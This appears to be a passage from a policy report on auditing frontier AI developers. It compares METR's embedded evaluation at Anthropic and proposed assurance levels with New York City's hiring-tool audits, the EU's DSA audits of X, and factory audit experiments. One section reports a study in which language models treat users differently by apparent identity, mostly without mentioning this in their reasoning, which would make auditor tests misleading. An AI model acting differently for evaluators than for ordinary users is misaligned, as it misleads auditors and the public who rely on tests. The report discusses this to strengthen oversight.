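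A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, receive the full report, that the auditor confirm the public summary is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. A regulator with a legal right to the full report would help most, because the committee could only ask for it.

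### Friendship, money and a shortage of experts

The proposal includes interviews at every assurance level, following Chiodo's point that auditors need access to people. It also suggests that auditors draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

But evaluators who see the same people every day may come to like them. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and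 that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic can end its voluntary arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, and a well-written law could remove that power. The concern about friendship has less support so far, since METR publicly disputed Anthropic's view of its warning threshold within three months of arriving. But the disagreement was fairly mild, and friendships take time to form. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of auditors' interests and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and the companies they audit.

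Auditors paid by the companies they audit face a similar pressure, which the Illinois independence rules only partly remove. METR avoids it by taking no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and donations may not be enough to fund such work at every developer.

The proposal lists other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and the businesses that buy AI services. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The proposal doesn't recommend one of these options, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 and would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3. Another approach is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors, and researchers have tested this with factories. The Decoder reports that Anthropic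 has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that outside organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. It would also let lead auditors hire specialists for each subject and would train academics to do some of the work. This could increase the number of auditors fairly quickly, though a team of part-time specialists may be worse at noticing problems that fall between their subjects.

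### Models that respond to who is asking

Auditors' tests may also mislead, as the Transluce study of August 2026 suggested. The study, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examined how models respond to the user's apparent identity. Models often have this information. For example, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model a logged-in user's email address.

The researchers created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the user. The tasks included predicting what the model would do in an ethical dilemma, estimating whether it could solve a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful.

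Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted was on average only 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, this confidence fell by 5 points and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With unknown employees of AI organisations, the shifts were in the same direction as with the well-known figures, but smaller.

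Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered stated confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still changed. An auditor who reads the reasoning would therefore usually find no sign that the user's identity had affected the model.

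These results suggest that auditors should avoid testing only from accounts that carry their own names and employers. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the company has deployed the same model that the auditor tested, but that model could still treat customers differently from auditors. The results don't show that models are hiding dangerous behaviour from auditors, because the tasks were narrow and the study found nothing obviously harmful.

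Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could test unusual situations through ordinary-looking accounts, then compare the results with logs of real use. Steinhardt acknowledges that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

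### A field test on two systems

Nobody has tested the four levels against each other, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried a smaller assurance method on working systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert and four colleagues presented in June 2026, describes the method's four tools: a chart of who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, a guide for interviewing those people, a scoring table for comparing their answers and the technical evidence with good practice, and a report template for organising the recommendations.

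The team applied the method to two systems. One labels business documents at a large private firm, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The team also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance about whether the method seemed sound and usable.

They found early evidence that it was comprehensive, worked in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

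This is encouraging but very limited evidence. The researchers tested their own method, so a different team might have found it harder to use or noticed fewer problems. They had no similar unassessed systems for comparison, and they didn't try to show whether better procedures cause better results. They call for larger and longer studies. The test shows that outside assessors can find problems when an organisation cooperates, which is a modest but necessary first step.

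### What the checks cost

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Automation may reduce these costs, although auditors may spend the savings on more computing power.

METR's work at Anthropic offers a rough check on the cost estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's time. Assuming a year of an evaluator's time costs $400,000 including overheads, the work cost METR about $210,000. That is below the estimate, even though METR had better access than AAL-1 requires. But the work covered a narrow subject, and Anthropic supplied the AI models METR used to analyse data.

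The European Commission published cost estimates with its 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification to add €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A supporting study by the research and consulting organisations CEPS, ICF and Wavestone estimated that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These estimates predate the final law. The cost per system can also understate the burden on a small vendor with one product, which has to recover the whole cost of its management system from that product.

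Certification bodies generally quote a price for each client, so ISO/IEC 42001 certification has no standard price. Audit time is a reasonable basis for an estimate. Sigman's account of the process suggests two days for stage 1 and a week for stage 2 at a small firm. Another day for the report brings the total to eight working days for one auditor.

The table compares the first-year cost of a certificate for a 50-person firm with the cost of an AAL-2 audit for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the Illinois threshold.

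| Item | 50-person firm: ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Developer: AAL-2 audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue | $10 million (assumption) | $500 million (given) |
| Auditor's fee | Eight days at $2,000 a day (assumptions): $16,000, or 0.16% of revenue | $1 million (low end of the published estimate): 0.20% |
| Staff time | Half of one employee's year, at $150,000 a year (assumptions): $75,000, or 0.75% | Five employees for three months, at $600,000 a year each (assumptions): $750,000, or 0.15% |
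| Delay | Two weeks' lost sales of a product that brings in 20% of revenue (assumptions): $77,000, or 0.77% | The same assumptions: $3.8 million, or 0.77% |
| Total | $168,000, or 1.7% | $5.6 million, or 1.1% |

The auditor's fee is a small part of the total in both cases. The small firm's main disadvantage is staff time, since a firm with 50 employees has to write policies and assess risks just as one with 5,000 does. A firm that already holds an information-security certificate could reuse some of that work and might need much less staff time.

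Delay is the largest cost for both the small firm and the developer, but also the easiest to avoid. Customers may buy two weeks later, in which case the sales aren't lost. The Illinois audit isn't tied to releases, so it doesn't have to delay them. Without delay, the cost falls to 0.9% of revenue for the small firm and 0.35% for the developer. A review that has to finish before each release would cause delay again, and a developer that releases several models a year could bear that cost several times.

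The table leaves out later years, when the small firm would pay for shorter surveillance audits and the developer for another full audit. It also leaves out any savings from preventing an accident, which could be far larger than the costs but are much harder to estimate.

Requiring the same audit depth from both companies would take a much larger share of the small firm's revenue than of the developer's. Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would take 3% of the small firm's revenue in fees alone, and an AAL-2 audit would take at least 10%. If AAL-3 cost $5 million a year, the small firm would spend half its revenue on it, compared with 1% for the developer.

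## Two audit mandates with a record: New York City hiring tools and Europe's large online platforms

Illinois won't have any frontier AI audits to study until 2028, but two other audit mandates have applied since 2023. New York City requires employers to get a yearly outside audit of their automated hiring tools, and the EU requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Both mandates have produced enough public records to compare what the law required with what companies and auditors did.

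### What New York City's bias audit measures

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in choosing people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must hire an independent auditor to examine the tool every year, publish the results on their website and tell applicants about the tool. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per day. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who have no duties under the law.

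The audit consists mainly of calculating impact ratios. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

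Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of four groups.

| Group | Applicants moved forward | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White women | 44 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 44 | 1.00 |
| White men | 40 | 0.91 |
| Black women | 30 | 0.68 |

The tool moves 42% of men and 37% of women forward, so the impact ratio for women is 0.88. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.88. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Both ratios are above that threshold, so the separate figures for sex and race look acceptable. Only the figures that combine sex and race show how badly Black women do.

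However, the employer could publish the 0.68 and keep using the tool. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and doesn't require the employer to fix anything, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The audit also leaves out age and disability. The CV-ranking tool described earlier, which gave older applicants no credit for their early jobs, could therefore get excellent ratios. So could a tool that chose applicants at random, because the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good candidates. Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law also doesn't require employers to monitor the tool between audits.

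The auditor decides much of the method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can exclude data from particular periods if the published results disclose this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the main difficulties they met at the auditing firm Eticas.

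### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

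The sample favoured employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But a wider search a year later didn't find many more audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to comply.

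The uncertainty comes mostly from the word "substantially". Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides conclusions based on other factors. Suppose two banks lease the same tool, and one tells recruiters to interview the applicants with the highest scores while the other tells them to give the score and the cover letter equal weight. Only the first bank needs an audit, and applicants have no way to check whether the second bank's recruiters read the cover letters. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

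Employers' discretion may also have affected which results became public. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But people in the audit industry told the researchers that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

Those clients may have been acting on sensible legal advice. A published ratio of 0.68 could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and the damages could far exceed the fine for publishing nothing, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year. Employers with bad results therefore have more reason to hide them, so the public record probably makes the tools look fairer than they are.

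The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Dropping a tool helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are fairer than the tool was, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

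### What the state found when it checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. This approach suits the law poorly because violations are hard to see. An applicant who can't find an audit has no way of knowing whether the employer needed one. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department had received two complaints by the time the state reviewed its work.

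New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published that review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The state auditors made 12 test calls to check how complaints were handled, and 75% of the calls were misrouted.

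The state auditors also tested the department's checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 possible violations that it had missed. Some of these may not be violations, because an employer might still show that its tool falls outside the law. But the law's vague wording can't explain the whole gap, since the department and the auditors were working with the same wording.

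The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers' lawyers have since predicted stricter enforcement. An August briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still highlighted the Comptroller's audit as the development to watch under the law.

### How the EU audits its largest platforms

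Companies have much less room to decide that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't apply to them, because the Commission designates each "very large" platform or search engine by name, generally once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 then requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. In the first round, in 2024, auditors reported on all 19 services. The second round of reports came out in late 2025, except those for the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

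Auditors check dozens of duties, ranging from publishing a contact address for authorities to assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health and children. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436, auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that they haven't missed an error or omission. They may examine documents and internal controls, interview staff, analyse data and run tests, including on algorithms.

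For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive**: the company complies.
- **Positive with comments**: it complies, but the auditor suggests improvements.
- **Negative**: it doesn't comply, and the auditor recommends how to fix the problem.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion about a duty, it must explain why. The company then has a month to issue an "audit implementation report" internally and to the regulators. In that report, it must either adopt the recommendations or justify refusing them and describe any alternative measures. It must publish both the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

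In the first round, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about every service except Wikipedia, according to an analysis by KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself.

### How deep the audits went

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors assessing systemic risk mostly checked procedures. They asked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a safeguard. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. None said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

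Auditors also applied different standards to the same duty. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how they examined eight platforms' rules for labelling influencers' paid posts. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked much more carefully than others.

The audit of X, formerly Twitter, shows the strengths and limits of a fairly tough auditor. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) drew on five months of questionnaires, document reviews, interviews and tests. FTI gave X a negative conclusion on reporting its content moderators' qualifications and language skills when X declined to discuss them live. But when X redacted the records that would have shown whether senior managers took part in risk decisions, FTI still gave it a positive conclusion with comments. FTI also accepted X's written description of how it would answer a regulator's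 request for data, because no regulator had made one yet.

### What the Commission found at X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking three of the duties FTI had audited. The Paypers' *European Commission fines X EUR 120 million under Digital Services Act* notes that this was the first decision of its kind under the DSA. The Commission didn't publish its reasoning, but a US congressional committee released the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) the following month, so the auditor's work can be compared with the regulator's.

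The DSA requires X to keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. Researchers must be able to search the archive by several criteria and query it through an API, which lets software retrieve data automatically.

| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | Commission, December 2025 | Main reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deceptive design | Negative: X had no established way to spot manipulative design | Breach: the paid blue checkmark misleads users | None: both found non-compliance |
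| Advertising archive: API | Test failed, but X passed overall | Breach | A miss by FTI |
| Advertising archive: search | Passed, with advice to allow searches across countries | Breach | Legal interpretation |
| Advertising archive: completeness | Passed | Breach: about half of the sampled advertisements were missing | A miss by FTI |
| Researchers' access to public data | Passed | Breach: four separate failures | Partly legal interpretation |

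When FTI tested the API, it got an error message and wrote that it couldn't reach reasonable assurance about this element. It still found X "compliant with this obligation overall", and it wrote "Not Applicable" in the part of its report for elements without reasonable assurance. The Commission later observed that the failed test alone pointed to a breach.

X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, six weeks before the audit ended. FTI may have run its test before or after that date. Either way, FTI had evidence that X wasn't meeting an explicit legal requirement and no later test showing that it was, but didn't treat the problem as a failure.

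FTI searched the archive and confirmed that each result contained the required information. This test can't detect advertisements missing from the archive, because they don't appear in the results. To find them, an auditor has to start with advertisements that users saw and look them up in the archive.

A researcher in France searched the archive for advertisements that 151 volunteers had seen on X between September 2023 and April 2024. The researcher found only 52% of a sample of 11,045 from large advertisers, and 58% of a random sample of 250. X objected that the study was small and covered only France, but the Commission found it sound and used it alongside its own tests. The study's dates fall within FTI's audit period, so a difference in timing doesn't explain the gap.

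The Commission also found that X made users wait about 200 seconds for each archive report, and that its own staff could get the same report in 15 seconds by bypassing the delay. X denied slowing the tool deliberately. FTI used the same tool but didn't mention the wait in its account of the archive.

**Search.** FTI and the Commission both found that a user could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. FTI considered this inconvenient and recommended an improvement, while the Commission considered it a breach of the requirement for "multicriteria queries". Counting this as a missed finding would be unfair, because nobody had published guidance on what the phrase meant. The Commission itself dropped one of its preliminary findings about the search criteria after reconsidering the law.

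**Researchers' access.** Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* lists the Commission's four objections: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting public data independently. An auditor could reasonably disagree with the Commission on the legal question of who is eligible, but could have learned a lot about the quality of X's reviews by following a few applications from start to finish.

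FTI had some warning, since the Commission had sent X its preliminary findings on all three duties on 12 July 2024, more than a month before FTI finished. The Commission's conclusions aren't final. X said in its published accounts, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*, that it intended to challenge the decision in court. A court could reject the Commission's reading of "multicriteria queries", but a failed API test and thousands of missing advertisements would be harder to explain away.

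X cited FTI's positive conclusion in its defence. The Commission replied that it doesn't have to accept an audit at face value. A weak audit can therefore do some harm by giving the company an argument against the regulator, though the argument failed in this case.

### What X did with a critical audit

FTI did better on systemic risk, where it was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions. Two of its findings come close to the work that matters most here, which is identifying conflicts and monitoring.

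The first concerns X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. FTI told X to assess the risks of each system, set measures of effectiveness and monitor the risks continuously. The other concerns a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI pointed out that leaving the posts up could also create risk and asked X to assess both effects.

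X refused to implement these recommendations. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The DSA allows a company to refuse if it gives reasons. X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to avoid conclusions on duties the Commission is investigating. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten such duties, including systemic risk and all three that led to the fine. BDO said it hadn't seen enough of the Commission's evidence to design proper tests. That does make testing harder, but FTI had tested the same duties while the investigation was open. In the first round of audits, the auditors of four other platforms also withheld conclusions on systemic risk. If auditors keep withholding conclusions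 in these cases, platforms will get the least outside scrutiny where a regulator already suspects a problem.

BDO's overall opinion was still negative, because of the ten gaps. It stated that the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments.

Because X changed auditors, it is hard to tell from the audit conclusions alone whether it improved. FTI had given X negative conclusions on protecting children, explaining how recommender systems rank posts, and two kinds of transparency reporting. A year later, BDO passed X on all of them. X may have fixed the problems, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy.

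The same doubt applies to the platforms as a group. KPMG (2026) found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. This could reflect real improvement, but KPMG's three categories add up to 100% in both years, which suggests that it left out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The negative share falls when an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, as BDO did for X's systemic risks, even if nothing has improved.

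The clearest documented change after an auditor's intervention was small. FTI noticed that X's internal instructions for handling certain data requests omitted a legal requirement that X suggest another way to provide the data if it asks to amend a request. X corrected the instructions before the audit ended. The correction took almost no effort, unlike continuous monitoring of its recommender systems, which X refused.

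X made larger commitments only after the fine. In July 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that X would improve the archive's search, speed it up, provide a working API and give eligible researchers free access to public data. FTI had recommended better search almost two years earlier.

### Coverage, criteria and enforcement

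The EU got audits from all 19 services in its first year, while New York City doesn't know how many employers owe one. Part of the difference is scale, since a city can't designate thousands of employers by name. But it could require any employer that uses screening software to publish a short statement of why the law doesn't apply. An employer would then risk a penalty for a false statement, and applicants could complain about it. The Illinois thresholds for computing power and revenue should leave AI developers less room to argue that they're exempt than the word "substantially" in New York City's law leaves employers.

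New York City's law gives auditors an exact formula but no pass mark, so even a very bad result has no consequences under the law. The EU requires auditors to decide whether a company complies but gives them few benchmarks for systemic risk. Precise criteria would help, but they wouldn't be enough. The requirement for an API was very precise, and X still passed. If auditors had been obliged to reach a negative conclusion whenever a company failed a test of an explicit requirement, X would not have passed.

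Many of the most revealing findings in both places came from people the companies hadn't hired. Students discovered how few employers had posted audits, state officials found violations the city had missed, and a researcher with 151 volunteers found gaps in X's archive. They could do this because the laws had made some evidence public. Outsiders can't see an AI developer's internal monitoring, so an auditor's mistake there could go unnoticed for much longer.

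The Commission has made X's next audit stricter in one respect, by requiring X to fully implement any recommendations. X has six months from July 2026 to carry out its plan, after which an outside auditor must assess the changes. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission still judged the audit arrangements insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

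## Factories: experiments that measured audits, inspections and certificates

The records from New York City and the EU show what auditors found, but not whether audited companies behaved better than similar unaudited ones. The best evidence on that comes from outside AI, mostly from factories, where researchers can measure harms such as smoke, wastewater and injuries.

### How plants in Gujarat bought good reports

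Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to get an outside environmental audit every year. Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016) explains that the audits were meant to help the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

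The system had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Gujarat's rules were stricter in these respects than those of Illinois, which requires neither a licence nor a change of auditor.

The safeguards didn't work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry groups went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored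 the results.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the plants at random and ran the experiment throughout 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Experiment (233 plants) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
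| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checks the auditor's readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

For the repeat measurements, which the researchers call backchecks, the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. Towards the end of the experiment, they also backchecked some of the plants under the usual system, which showed how inaccurate those auditors' reports were.

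The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors placed almost three quarters of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the backchecks found only 19% there. A false reading in that range, such as 140, makes a plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

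The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported more plants just below the dust limit than the backchecks found.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors. This is strong evidence against the auditee-pays model, at least in a market where nobody checks the auditors.

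About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the plants under the new rules, on average by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

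The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them still exceeded the limits. These plants probably cut the most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly when the plants expected a severe penalty.

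Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants chose their auditors, auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. An industry levy to pay AI auditors, one of the options in *Frontier AI Auditing*, might therefore achieve little if developers could still choose their auditors.

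### More inspections, slightly more compliance

The same economists also tested whether more frequent inspections by the regulator's own staff would help. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that evaluates social policies, the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections between 2009 and 2011. They guaranteed each of these plants at least one inspection a year and made additional inspections likely. The regulator could not choose which of the 481 plants received the additional inspections.

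*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that more than doubled the number of inspections but only slightly increased plants' compliance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

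Random assignment worked for auditors because it stopped plants from hiring lenient ones, but it did not work for inspections because it wasted many visits on plants with no serious violation to find.

These results limit the case for auditing AI companies more often. A second audit each year of a well-guarded public chatbot may add less than a first audit of a riskier model that the company uses internally. But to choose audits this way, a regulator has to know which models are riskier. Gujarat's regulator could use years of inspection records to guess which plants were dirty, while a new AI regulator would start with much less information.

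### Safety inspections and jobs in California

Inspections can also reduce accidents. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA hadn't inspected.

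Levine (2012) summarised the results in testimony to Congress. After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their workers' compensation claims cost 26% less. The reduction in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over that time.

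The inspections did not detectably reduce employment. Employment rose by an estimated 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The effect on sales is less certain, with an interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had failed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

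Levine and colleagues measured injuries by counting compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that US employers must keep. Inspectors often find that a log is incomplete and make the employer improve it, so recorded injuries can rise even if the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them heavily for poor records.

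Anyone who tries to measure the effect of AI audits will face the same problem. A developer that starts monitoring its models properly after an audit will probably report more incidents than it did before, and more than developers that don't monitor theirs. If legislators judged the Illinois audit by the number of reported incidents, a useful audit could appear to make AI more dangerous.

The California study isn't quite a true experiment. A review by the US Department of Labor rates its evidence as moderate because the researchers didn't have the full list from which Cal/OSHA randomly selected firms, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list. The comparison is more credible because the inspected and uninspected firms had similar injury records before the inspections.

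The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces, most of them with very high injury rates. Being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

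This figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because the regulator never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later inspected about a quarter of those not selected. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better, which is consistent with the inspection experiment in Gujarat.

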